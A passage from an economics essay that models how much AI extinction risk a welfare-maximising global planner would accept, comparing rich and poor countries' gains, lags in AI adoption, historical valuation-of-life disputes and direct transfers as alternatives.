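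The threshold for γ = 2 is so low because v is only 0.4 for someone on $8,000, below the minimum of 1 that Rosen's argument allows. Raising v to 1 would raise the threshold to 1.7%, and measured values of v would raise it further. For very poor people, the value of 2 that Coefficient Giving uses implies a threshold of 3.3%, and the central figure of 4.6 from the survey in Ghana and Kenya implies 7.7%. With the elasticities that Masterman and Viscusi recommend, v is 7.9, so the poor would have to grow at 13%, faster than the rich, before the planner became the less cautious one (own calculations).

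The threshold doesn't depend on the number of poor people or on how the planner weighs one person's well-being against another's. The number of poor people does affect how far the planner's answer moves from the rich country's. Counting a unit of a poor person's utility double, or half, would leave the individual break-even risks unchanged and only shift where the planner's average falls between them.

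Models with one average person can understate the break-even risk. Growiec and Prettner's planner, for example, considers only humanity's total consumption. If everyone in the five-person world consumed the average amount, the break-even risk with 10% growth for all would be 2.1% under log utility, close to the correct 2.4%. With a γ of 2, it would be 6.6% instead of 15% (own calculations). Averaging consumption first leaves out the poorest people, for whom growth matters most and who, in the formula, have the least to lose.

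The planner would also stop later than the rich person. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, 10% growth for everyone and log utility, the planner would stop after 58 years, by which time the total chance of extinction is 44%, while the rich person would stop after 40 years. If γ is 2, the planner would stop after 19 years and the rich person after 4.5 (own calculations).

Who gets the growth matters even more when society adopts AI permanently and faces a single risk at the start. With Jones's growth and discount rates and log utility, the planner would accept a risk of up to 44% if everyone benefits, compared with 36% for the rich person alone. If growth for poor people stays at the ordinary 2% a year, the planner would accept only 13%. With a γ of 2, the planner would accept 22% if everyone benefits and 1.3% if only the rich person does, and the rich person would accept 4.9% (own calculations).

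### Whether governments take too much risk

A government that runs a dangerous AI endangers foreigners as well as its own citizens. If it ignores foreigners when deciding how much risk to accept, it leaves out both their deaths and their gains. It will accept more risk than is good for the world if the omitted deaths outweigh the omitted gains, and less if the gains are larger.

Suppose the annual risk is 2% and every country would grow at 10%. Under log utility, the rich country is too cautious, because it refuses to run the AI even though the planner would accept a risk of up to 2.4%. If the risk is instead 1.2% and poor countries would grow at only 2%, the rich country runs the AI even though the risk exceeds the planner's limit of 0.9%.

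When governments all decide on the same AI, they can't all accept more risk than the planner would, because the planner's limit is an average of theirs. They can if each runs its own AI and keeps the growth for itself. A rich country would then accept a 1.7% risk from its AI, while the planner would accept at most 0.5%. A group of poor countries with their own AI would accept 2.7%, while the planner would accept at most 1.9% (own calculations, with log utility). Much of the worry about national choices is therefore about how widely the gains would spread.

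The argument that countries will neglect safety research is stronger. A country that pays to make AI less dangerous without slowing growth bears the whole cost, but everyone becomes safer. In the five-person world, the rich person has 6 of the 20.8 units of utility at stake under log utility. A government that represents only that person would count 29% of the benefit of a safer AI, or 43% if γ is 2 (own calculations).

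Chevalier finds some evidence of free-riding in asteroid defence. She estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, roughly in line with its lower value of a statistical life (VSL), and that other countries spend almost nothing. She expects similar free-riding on AI safety. She also warns that if the United States restrains its own AI development, countries with a higher marginal utility from immediate economic gains may respond by taking more risk.

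By the planner's rule, this response isn't always harmful. At an annual risk of 1.8%, the rich country in the example would refuse to run an AI, and the poor countries would run one for themselves. The planner would agree with the poor countries, because 1.8% is just below the 1.9% limit for an AI that benefits only the poor. The rich person would still face a danger they had rejected and get nothing in return.

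This all assumes that governments act on their citizens' preferences. Growiec and Prettner doubt that they will. They expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision, and suspect that such people are unusually tolerant of extinction risk. These leaders may also feel that competition forces them to take the gamble. The decision would then not be determined by any single nation's preference or by the average across nations.

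### Other ways of adding people up

Climate economists have faced a similar problem for decades, because countries with very different incomes share one atmosphere. Many of their models use Negishi weights, which count a dollar the same in every region. This preserves the present distribution of income and removes the extra value of poor people's gains. In the five-person world with 10% growth for all, these weights would lower the break-even risk from 2.4% to 1.9% under log utility, and from 15% to 2.8% if γ is 2 (own calculations).

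Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains that without these weights, the optimal policy in the models would be to equalize incomes across the world, which modellers regarded as unrealistic. Stanton objects that modellers use diminishing marginal utility to count a dollar as less valuable to richer future generations, but not to richer countries today. An economist would be similarly inconsistent if they used diminishing marginal utility to argue that Americans should be cautious about AI, but ignored it without giving a reason when comparing Americans with Ethiopians.

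*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) is the closest published parallel to the planner's rule. It studies the case where all countries must charge the same price for carbon emissions. The best price for the world is an average of the prices that individual countries would choose. Negishi weights make this average behave like "one dollar, one vote", while counting everyone's utility equally brings it close to "one person, one vote". Counting utility equally gives a higher carbon price than Negishi weights if and only if poorer countries want a higher one.

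In Lang's simulations, giving poor people's utility its full weight raises the best uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. This is mainly because of Africa, which has the highest climate damages and the fastest population growth, and whose preferred price is more than twice that of the United States. The same weighting makes climate policy stricter but, if the growth from AI is shared, makes AI policy more permissive. The effects differ because poor people are especially exposed to climate damage, whereas everyone is equally exposed to the danger from AI and, under the formula, poor people have more to gain relative to what they would lose.

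Lang also shows that the world can do better by charging rich countries more for carbon than poor ones. Extinction risk from AI is the same for everyone, so a planner can't set different levels of it for rich and poor countries.

"Prioritarian" moral theories give the interests of worse-off people more weight than a plain sum of utilities does. Bostrom considers such a view, but he applies it to old and young people, not to differences between countries. Doubling the weight on the four poor people's utility moves the log-utility limit from 2.4% to 2.5% if their growth is 10%, and from 0.9% to 0.7% if it is 2% (own calculations). The extra weight doesn't always favour growth because it applies to poor people's deaths as well as their gains.

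Growiec and Prettner mention the extreme version, associated with Rawls, in which only the worst-off person counts. In the example, this planner would adopt the poor person's own limit of 2.7%, or 0.5% if the poor grow at 2%. If the growth never reached the poor, the planner would reject any risk.

### Counting a poor person's death as a smaller loss

Under this rule, the planner adds up people's utilities from being alive, and a poor person has less utility to lose. With log utility, the planner in the example would let three poor people die to save two rich ones. With a γ of 2, the planner would be indifferent between saving one rich person and saving three poor ones (own calculations). Most people would find this repugnant, and it directly affects the AI decision, because a smaller loss from extinction means a higher acceptable risk.

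A defender of summing utility can reply that the sum is impartial because a unit of utility counts the same whoever has it, and that a poor person's death counts for less only because poverty has made that person's life worse. But this reply makes the person's poverty a reason to give less weight to their death. The evidence for how much worse their life is is also weak, since consumption doesn't measure well how much someone enjoys their children or friends.

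The planner could instead count every death at the rich person's value of 6 units, and continue to value gains in consumption by each person's marginal utility. The total at stake in the example is then 30 units. These are the resulting limits (own calculations):

| Growth for the poor | Log utility, standard sum | Log utility, equal lives | γ = 2, standard sum | γ = 2, equal lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
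| 10% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 15% | 7% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

Under log utility with equal growth, the limit falls back to exactly 1.7%, the same as the rich person's own limit. With a γ of 2, it stays well above 1.7% because a given percentage gain is still worth more to the poor. Most estimates of γ imply a smaller effect.

Valuing lives equally is also awkward, because it can lead a planner to overrule a unanimous choice by the people whose lives are at risk. Suppose the rich person doesn't exist and the four poor people must decide whether to run an AI with a 2% annual risk. Under log utility, each of them would accept up to 2.7%, so all four want to run it. A planner who values their lives at 6 units would accept only up to 1.7%, and so refuses.

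One response is that people may accept danger only because they are desperate, so a planner should look for another way to relieve their poverty before acting on their choice. This is reasonable if another way exists, but otherwise refusing the AI leaves them as poor as before.

The conflict may also be less severe than Jones's formula suggests. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, as some reviews estimate, then v is 6 for both poor and rich. With log utility for comparing gains, a year of life is then worth 6 units for everyone. The planner could respect people's own choices about risk and still count their deaths equally, with a limit of 1.7% for the whole world.

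### The World Bank memo

Economists have twice caused international rows by reasoning that a risk of death costs less when poor people bear it. The first row began with a memo on whether the World Bank should encourage polluting industries to move to poorer countries. Lawrence Summers, then the Bank's chief economist, signed the memo, which was dated 12 December 1991. *Larry Summers' War Against the Earth* (Vallette 1999), a hostile article in the magazine CounterPunch, reprinted the text.

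The memo gave three reasons. First, economists measure the cost of ill health by lost earnings, so pollution costs least where wages are lowest. Second, the first units of pollution probably do little harm, which makes thinly populated African countries "UNDER-polluted". Third, people demand a cleaner environment as they get richer. The memo argued that a one-in-a-million change in the chance of prostate cancer will worry people less in a country where 200 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five.

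The last of these is close to the claim that v rises with consumption. In the terms used earlier, the memo assumed a high income elasticity of demand for safety and concluded that moving danger to the poor would raise world welfare.

José Lutzenberger, Brazil's environment secretary, wrote to Summers that his reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane". The memo's closing paragraph had already addressed moral objections of this kind, saying that people could use them against every World Bank proposal for freer trade.

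The memo's origin helps explain that remark. According to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), Lant Pritchett, an economist at the Bank, wrote it as part of a seven-page critique of a draft report that claimed free trade would bring environmental benefits to developing countries. Pritchett says he meant the passage on pollution as an ironic aside about where such reasoning could lead, and that someone later removed the context and leaked a one-page version. Summers had signed the memo after a cursory review and took responsibility for it. He later told the New Yorker that the basic sentiment was "obviously all wrong".

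If Pritchett's account is right, the passage was meant to test an argument by its consequences, and it is also useful for testing the argument about AI. Exporting waste moves a danger from the rich to the poor. An AI that might kill everyone puts both in the same danger, so the rich don't gain safety at the expense of the poor. This difference is important, but less so if the rich keep most of the growth. In the log-utility example, poor people whose incomes grow at 2% would accept an annual risk of only 0.5%. A rich country that ran an AI with a 1% risk would expose them to a danger they would refuse, for a benefit that went mainly to others.

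Governments eventually rejected the trade that the memo described. Vallette reports that in 1994 almost every country except the United States agreed, under the Basel Convention, to ban hazardous waste exports from the rich countries of the OECD to countries outside it. Such a ban applies even when a poor country's government would accept the waste for the money, so the parties evidently didn't think that government's consent was enough to justify the trade.

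### The dispute over lives in the 1995 climate report

The second dispute was over a chapter in the second major report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The chapter estimated the cost of the damage from global warming, including deaths. In *Global row over value of human life*, the journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported that the chapter used a VSL of $1.5 million for the richest countries and $100,000 for poorer ones.

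In July 1995, in Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the chapter's summary. They wanted every life to be given the same value, preferably the higher one. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already written to other ministers calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a British critic of the IPCC's economics, argued that the low values changed the policy advice. He read the chapter as putting the damage from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output and the cost of preventing it at more than 2%, so governments could conclude that doing little was cheaper.

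The economist David Pearce, who co-wrote the chapter, refused to revise it. He told the magazine that a common value might be legitimate, but that the IPCC hadn't asked his team for one. He said that using the average for everyone would barely change the overall result, and that there was no scientific basis for using the highest value. He also denied that the chapter justified inaction. He told Times Higher Education that the report merely recorded that people value risks differently, partly because of their incomes, and that valuing everyone equally would lead to "allocating all our national income to life-saving".

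His distinction between the average and the highest value matters for AI. If deaths occur in proportion to population, as they would in extinction, replacing each country's value with the population average leaves the total loss unchanged. In the five-person world, giving each person the average utility of about 4.2 units leaves the total at 20.8, so the planner's limit remains 2.4% (own calculation). Valuing all lives equally therefore lowers the acceptable risk only if the common value is above the average.

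Meyer also objected that the chapter valued future deaths in poor countries as if incomes there would stay low, while other parts of the IPCC's work assumed that they would rise. People who become richer will pay more for safety. This objection applies with more force to AI, because AI growth of 10% a year would make someone on $4,000 as rich as today's average American in 23 years. An extinction after that would kill people whose lives even the original method would value at the American rate. The planner's stopping rule allows for this, since utility rises with consumption, but a calculation that based the value of each life on today's income would not.

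The IPCC later moved towards uniform values. Its 2001 *Working Group III* report said that many analysts consider unequal values unacceptable for a policy the international community must decide together. The report described using an average VSL in all countries and cited an estimate of about 1 million euros. According to IPCC (2007), the 2001 report had recommended uniform values to treat all human beings as equal. David Pearce had meanwhile worked on a formal reply to the critics, *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation* (Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, 1998). It found that damage estimates were quite sensitive to how economists weighted rich and poor regions and to the values they used for each.

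The 2001 report also pointed out that uniform values are equivalent to weighting money by income with an elasticity of one, as log utility implies. In the five-person example, the rich person's year of life is worth about $240,000 and the poor person's about $15,000. That ratio of 16 to 1 is close to the 15 to 1 that caused the row in Geneva. Under log utility, a dollar counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income, which reduces the ratio to 1.6 to 1 (own calculations). If the VSL had been proportional to income, the weighting would have eliminated the difference.

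The planner's sum is therefore much less unequal than the method the delegates vetoed. It becomes fully equal if the planner also raises each poor person's 3.7 units to 6.

Valuing everyone's life at the American dollar figure is a different policy, and David Pearce's warning about it has some force. At $240,000 for a year of life, a 1% chance of losing that year would count as a $2,400 loss, or 60% of what someone on $4,000 consumes. If the planner used this value for deaths while counting gains in plain dollars, the limit in the log-utility example would fall to 0.5%, even with 10% growth for everyone (own calculations). The planner would then value poor people's lives at the rich rate, but each extra dollar of their income no more than a rich person's. Valuing lives equally in units of utility avoids this, because the poor person's $400 raise then counts as much as the rich person's $4,000.

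## How much AI-driven growth would reach poor countries

In the five-person example with log utility, the global planner accepts more risk than the rich country only if AI raises poor people's consumption at least 62% as fast as rich people's. Earlier technologies often fell well short of that. Mali's GDP per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving, although the inventions of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached Mali.

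Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in developing countries, has modelled how AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries again. He assumes that AI greatly accelerates growth in frontier economies, the technologically leading countries where the growth would arrive first, and examines what happens to other countries.

### How a delay becomes an income gap

The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. People or machines can do each task, and firms hand a task to machines once machines are cheaper. If machines do a share f of the tasks, an economy with K machines and L workers produces

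Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

Every task is necessary, so as long as some tasks need people, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains. This limit weakens as f, the share of tasks machines can do, rises, and it disappears when f reaches 1. The economy can then grow as fast as machines can build more machines.

Latham-Proença takes the growth rate at that point, 18% a year, from a paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their model it equals (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04)/γ, with γ set to 2. The 0.50 means that a machine produces half its own value each year, the 0.10 is wear and tear, and the 0.04 reflects people's impatience. A higher γ lowers growth because people invest less. Latham-Proença values the resulting income with log utility, which is not quite consistent because log utility means a γ of 1. Setting γ to 1 in the growth formula too would give growth of 36% a year,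 but people would have to invest 92% of everything they produced (own calculations).

Poorer economies automate later, partly because their workers are cheap. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000 a year, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. The wage gap overstates how much less automation would save in Malawi, since a Malawian accountant, for example, may also process fewer accounts in a year. But machines also cost more to use where interest rates are high, the power supply is unreliable and engineers are scarce.

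In the model, these disadvantages produce an adoption lag of D years:

D = h × log₂(R)

where h is the number of years it takes for machine costs to halve, and R is how many times less favourable the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer economy. If the ratio is ten times worse and costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years. The poorer economy then follows the same path as the frontier, D years behind.

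The delay stays the same length, but its cost in income grows. Latham-Proença compares this to two cyclists who are 30 seconds apart when the leader starts downhill. The distance between them increases even if they pedal equally hard. It stops increasing once both are going downhill at full speed, and by then a poorer economy's income is smaller than it would have been without the delay by a factor of

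income gap = e^(BD)

where B is the amount that full automation adds to yearly growth. In the central case, growth rises from 2% to 18%, so B is 16 percentage points. With a ten-year lag, the gap is e^1.6, or about 5.

### What the delay costs

The central case assumes that frontier economies take 15 years to automate fully. Latham-Proença allows a few years for research and software and about another decade for factories, power plants, regulation and reorganising firms. Frontier growth reaches 4.4% after 5 years, 12% after 10 and 18% after 15 (own calculations from the model's formulas).

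The results cover the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, which the model counts as part of the frontier. These people start with an average income of $4,200. After 25 years, their average income would be about $108,000 if they adopted AI at the same time as the frontier, $22,000 if they adopted it ten years later, and $7,800 if AI never affected their growth (own calculations). Even with the ten-year delay, their income would be nearly three times what it would be without AI.

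Each year of faster adoption would be worth about $42.6 trillion in income, more than a third of what the world produces in a year. In Coefficient Giving's units, it would be worth as much as saving 115 million lives. The second figure isn't a conversion of the first, because Latham-Proença discounts the dollars by 4% a year but not the well-being, which he measures with log utility. With the v of 4.6 from the survey in Ghana and Kenya, the number of lives would fall to 50 million (own calculation).

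Based on these figures, Latham-Proença suggests that faster catch-up growth might be the second most important goal for human welfare, after preventing an AI catastrophe. A year of faster adoption is worth as much in these units as cutting the immediate risk of extinction by 1.4 percentage points, if only the 8.3 billion people alive today count (own calculation). But the comparison assumes that AI-driven growth will happen. It measures the harm of getting AI late, not the harm of never getting it, so it can't show how much extinction risk would be worth accepting to get AI at all.

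The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the results. The welfare losses are Latham-Proença's estimates over 25 years, in quadrillions of Coefficient Giving's dollars. The final income gaps are this report's calculations from e^(BD).

| Assumption | Welfare loss from the delay | Final income gap |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 6.14 | 5.0 |
| Lag of 5 years | 3.71 | 2.2 |
| Lag of 20 years | 7.57 | 25 |
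| Machines take over 50% of the tasks people now do | 2.28 | 1.8 |
| Machines take over 75% of them | 3.96 | 2.7 |
| Growth of 10% under full automation | 3.17 | 2.2 |
| Growth of 30% under full automation | 10.42 | 16 |
| Frontier automates in 5 years | 9.00 | 5.0 |
| Frontier automates in 30 years | 2.43 | 5.0 |

The row in which the frontier automates in five years is probably too pessimistic. Such a fast transition would most likely result from rapidly falling machine costs, which would also shorten the lag. If costs fell three times as fast as in the central case, the frontier would automate in five years and poorer economies would follow about three years later, leaving a gap of only 1.7 (own calculation). Latham-Proença acknowledges that a fast takeoff and a long lag don't fit together well.

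### How long the lag might be

The ten-year lag comes mainly from research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who tracked 25 technologies across 139 countries over about two centuries. The slowest adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after the fastest, and mobile phones about eight years after. Delays were much longer for older technologies. But once a technology had arrived, non-Western countries used it on average only 47% as intensively as Western ones, and this gap has been growing. Latham-Proença adds a few years to the lag to allow for the gap, and takes lags of 15 and 20 years seriously.

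A few extra years of delay can't represent a country that never catches up. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, points out that electricity and computers are still not fully in use in much of the world. The few poor countries that did catch up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and robots might make that route impossible. Latham-Proença accepts that assuming a full catch-up is probably too optimistic, but replies that a permanent shortfall would make efforts to speed up adoption more valuable. That is right, but a permanent shortfall would also weaken the case for accepting AI risk on behalf of the poor.

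Others expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. For example, a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers could use AI for advice. Strict regulation in rich countries could also let poorer ones catch up. Latham-Proença finds both arguments plausible but thinks high machine costs and low wages will matter more. Latham-Proença also expects competition between the United States, China and Europe to discourage strict regulation.

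### How fast the frontier might grow

Many economists would reject the 18%. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving very fast, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4% to 5% more reasonable. If growth peaked at 4.5%, a ten-year lag would leave only a 1.3-fold gap. AI would then add 2.5 percentage points a year to American growth, and the average American's break-even annual risk would be about 0.4% instead of 1.7% (own calculations). Slower growth reduces the harm from the lag, but it also lowers the risk that anyone should accept.

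Latham-Proença replies that such forecasts assume only partial automation, whereas the model describes what happens if machines can do almost everything. He concedes that the argument matters much less if AI automates only office work, because poorer countries, with their many young workers, could then specialise in physical production.

After the 25 years, the gap could stay at five times, keep growing, shrink as the AI boost fades, or close because poor countries grow faster than the frontier. Latham-Proença writes that if people could be confident of the last outcome, the right policy would be to accelerate AI and not worry about catch-up growth. But that outcome would require growth to come mainly from ideas that poor countries can copy for free, and in this model growth comes from expensive machines.

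### Who can make use of AI

*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, identifies two main obstacles to AI-driven growth reaching poor countries, according to *Inteligencia Artificial* (Serrichio, 2026), an article for the Argentine news site Infobae. The first is that many poor countries lack the skills, institutions and equipment to use AI well. The second is that rich countries might buy most of the available AI services and drive up the price for everyone else.

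The lag could be longer than in the central case if poor countries are outbid for computing power. In Latham-Proença's model, machine costs fall equally fast everywhere. But if computing power is scarce, a New York law firm can pay far more for an hour of it than a clinic in rural Kenya can, even if the clinic would do more good with it. The clinic might then be unable to afford it for years, even as the technology improves. Latham-Proença mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the calculations, along with trade and flows of capital between countries.

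Björkegren and colleagues also cite a World Bank study of 1870 to 1990, when electricity spread. US GDP per person rose by about 775%, while in economies such as Chad and Ethiopia it rose by 60%. That is about 1.8% a year against 0.4%, so the poorer countries grew roughly a fifth as fast (own calculation).

In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Björkegren argues that cheap intelligence may be worth less in poor countries because its value depends on things they have less of, such as digital records, reliable electricity and experienced professionals. Assigning millions of data scientists to small farms probably wouldn't raise harvests much, because a shortage of data analysis isn't what holds those farms back. Companies in rich countries are adding AI to the jobs of existing knowledge workers, who make up 41% of the workforce there but less than 10% in low- and middle-income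 countries.

Björkegren also gives reasons for optimism. If intelligence becomes cheap enough, people may use it for problems that were never worth a professional's time. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, so a system that gave good medical advice by itself could help Kenyans more than one that made doctors more productive. By this argument, poor countries might gain most from the full automation of knowledge work, which many people in rich countries fear.

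The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of existing tools. It recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost systems adapted to local languages and needs. People can use these systems through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, and they already help with medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning. But nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), a press release for the report.

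The report estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and make workers substantially more productive in another 16.2%, according to a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). The corresponding figures for high-income countries are 14.2% and 18.7%. Less automation would spare many workers in poor countries from losing their jobs, but it also means that AI has less to speed up. If the two groups of jobs don't overlap, AI would affect 63% as large a share of jobs in poorer countries as in rich ones (own calculation). That is almost exactly the ratio the planner needs under log utility, but the comparison holds only if AI adds the same percentage to output for every job it affects.

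Actual use of AI is much less equal. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate that AI saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. In developing economies, almost all of the value comes from a small group of professionals. The paper's concentration index is close to its maximum of 1 in these economies, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income economies. On the IMF's summary page for the paper, they write that not having English as an official language is a barrier to wider use.

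This concentration weakens the argument from marginal utility. If most of the gains go to people like a bank manager in Nairobi, national income rises, but each extra dollar adds much less utility than it would for someone living on $800 a year. Latham-Proença's model has only average incomes, so it doesn't show this difference.

Access to AI alone may not spread the gains. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, another IMF working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) recommend building the skills people need to learn and adapt new technology, especially in countries below a threshold of education and skills. They also suggest using AI to make new technology cheaper to learn and put into practice. In an OECD paper, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues warn that poorer countries may benefit less because they have few knowledge-intensive services, where most of the gains occur.

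*What will AI do to global inequality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the World Bank's optimism with a warning from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) that AI is "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries". Both could be right, since AI could make poor countries richer than they would otherwise be and still leave them further behind rich ones, as it does in Latham-Proença's central case.

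### Lost exports and cheap imports

AI could also make some poor countries poorer. Many countries developed by selling labour-intensive goods to richer ones, and some now hope to do the same with online services. These services pay two to four times as much as manufacturing, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*. But AI can increasingly do this work, and if robots make factory labour cheap everywhere, low wages will attract fewer manufacturers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* presents a warning from Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that labour-saving AI could reverse the gains developing countries made from globalisation.

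Losses from AI could outweigh widespread small gains. Suppose a call-centre worker who earns three times what a local factory pays loses that job to AI and has to work at the factory. Under log utility, the worker's loss each year is about as large as the combined gain from a 10% raise for 11 or 12 other people (own calculation).

A high γ favours taking risks with AI only if poor people benefit, and they may instead lose. In the five-person world, suppose AI adds 10% a year to the rich person's consumption but cuts the poor people's by 1%. Under log utility, the planner's limit falls to 0.3% a year. With a γ of 2, the planner would reject the AI even if it were perfectly safe, because each percentage point that a poor person loses counts five times as much as one that the rich person gains (own calculations).

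Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, doubts that losing service exports would change much. In Tadepalli's view, growth led by exports like call centres no longer works, but it was always overrated. India and, to a lesser extent, the Philippines succeeded with it, and other countries might not have been able to copy them. Tadepalli instead expects growth to come from machines with AI built in, such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots. Poor countries would have to earn or borrow the money to buy them.

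In a follow-up post, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Latham-Proença likewise advises poor countries to acquire as many such machines as they can. He expects this to be hard, because exports will bring in less money and investors will prefer the high returns in rich countries. Rising demand for minerals and tourism would help some countries, but he doesn't expect it to close the gap.

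Poor people could still benefit from AI without much growth at home if it made the goods they import cheaper. The planner's rule depends on consumption, which can rise either because households earn more or because prices fall. Suppose a household always spends 30% of its budget on imported goods. If AI halved the price of those goods over ten years, the household's consumption would rise by 23%, or about 2.1% a year. Import prices would have to fall by about 19% every year for cheaper imports alone to match 62% of a 10% growth rate (own calculations).

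That is much faster than most prices fall, and people on very low incomes spend much of their money on food and housing, which may stay expensive. Latham-Proença adds that people need income to buy even cheap goods. But the objection is still partly right, because comparing GDP misses any benefit from better products at lower prices. A cheap drug that cured malaria would help a poor country far more than its effect on GDP suggests.

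### Whether poor countries would get enough of the growth

In the central case, poorer economies get much less than 62% of the frontier's AI growth for the first 20 years, then more. The table leaves out ordinary growth that would happen without AI (own calculations from Latham-Proença's formulas):

| Years since the takeoff began | Yearly growth added at the frontier | Yearly growth added in poorer economies | Poorer economies' share |
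|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 3.4 points | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 20 | 14.8 points | 3.4 points | 23% |
| 20 to 25 | 16 points | 13.6 points | 85% |
| After 25 | 16 points | 16 points | 100% |

In the example where poor people live on $8,000 a year, the required share is only 7% if γ is 2. The central case still falls short of that for the first decade, when poorer economies face the danger too but get no extra growth.

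But a delay in AI's benefits reaching poorer countries matters less if society adopts AI permanently, because those countries eventually get the full benefit. With Jones's growth and discount rates and log utility, a ten-year lag lowers the highest one-off risk that someone on $4,000 would accept from 46% to 41%, still above the average American's 36%. With a γ of 2, it lowers the cutoff for someone on $8,000 from 27% to 20%, compared with the American's 4.9%. The poorer person would be more cautious than the American only if the lag exceeded about 20 years in the first case or 49 years in the second (own calculations).

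A permanent shortfall in automation is more serious than a delay. If machines eventually took over all of people's tasks at the frontier but only half in poorer economies, AI would add 16 percentage points to growth at the frontier and 5.7 in poorer economies. The poorer economies' gain would be 36% of the frontier's, below the 62% needed under log utility. To reach 62%, they would have to automate about three-quarters of those tasks (own calculations).

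Near-term forecasts suggest a much smaller boost. Latham-Proença cites an IMF estimate that even with high adoption, AI would add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over ten years, or 0.4% a year. Under log utility, that would be enough only if AI added at most about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in rich countries (own calculation), and very few people would risk extinction for a gain that small.

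The longest lag that poor people could tolerate also depends on how much they value their own lives. Under log utility, the 20-year limit assumes that v is 3.7 for someone on $4,000. If v is 4.6, as the survey in Ghana and Kenya suggests for even poorer people, the limit falls to about 11 years (own calculation), only a year longer than Latham-Proença's central estimate of the lag.

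## Transfers, ordinary growth and delay as safer routes

Most of the break-even risks so far come from comparing a dangerous AI with a world in which poor people stay poor, or get richer by only 2% a year. That comparison favours the AI because it leaves out safer options. Rich countries could give poor people money, poor economies could grow faster without AI, and everyone could wait until AI is safer.

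### Giving the money directly

Under log utility, a dollar is worth 50 times as much to the person on $800 as to the average American. Transferring a dollar from the American to the poorer person therefore raises total well-being without risking anyone's life.

Suppose the American gives the poor person $400 a year, or 1% of American consumption. Each year, the American loses 0.01 units of utility and the poor person gains 0.41, about 40 times as much. The ratio is a little below 50 because the last of the 400 dollars does less good than the first. The gift immediately raises the poor person's consumption by half. AI growth of 10% a year would take four years to do the same, and at an annual extinction risk of 1%, there would be a 4% chance that both people die in that time. For the American, losing 1% of consumption every year is only as bad as a single 0.17% chance of extinction (own calculations).

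The result is similar in the planner's five-person world, which has one rich person on $40,000 and four poor people on $4,000. At an annual risk of 2%, a year of AI use that adds 10% to everyone's consumption narrowly passes the planner's test under log utility, with a net gain of 0.08 units a year. If the rich person instead gave each poor person $400 a year, they would get the same 10% raise, the rich person would lose 4% of consumption, and the net gain would be 0.34 units. AI use would do as well as the transfer only if its annual risk were below about 0.8% (own calculations).

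Transfers that would make a large difference to the poorest people would cost little by rich countries' standards. Giving an extra dollar a day to each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty would cost $296 billion a year before delivery costs, or about 1% of US GDP. By the OECD's count, its main donor countries gave about $212 billion in official aid in 2024, or 0.33% of their combined national income, and spent part of it on refugees inside their own borders. Meeting the United Nations target of 0.7% would have added roughly $240 billion (own calculations).

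The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar argument about climate policy in the 1990s. He reasoned that rich countries would pay most of the cost of cutting emissions, while most of the benefit would go to later generations in poor countries, who would probably be better off than their grandparents. He concluded that anyone who wanted to help poor people should ask whether the same money would do more good speeding up development now. Development would also protect people from climate change, because richer societies depend less on farming and have better health care.

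Schelling's comparison was used against an expensive safety measure, whereas the same reasoning applied to AI is a reason not to take a risk. But in both cases, someone defends a policy by pointing to poor people's needs, so the policy has to be compared with helping them directly.

A planner could make transfers and also run the AI, so transfers don't settle whether to run it. If the five people shared their consumption equally, each would have $11,200 a year, and the planner's limit would fall from 2.4% to 2.1% under log utility. In the version with a γ of 2 and poor people on $8,000, it would fall from 15% to 6.6%. Sharing would remove the extra willingness to take risks that comes from poverty, but everyone would still have some reason to want growth.

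### The reply that transfers aren't on offer

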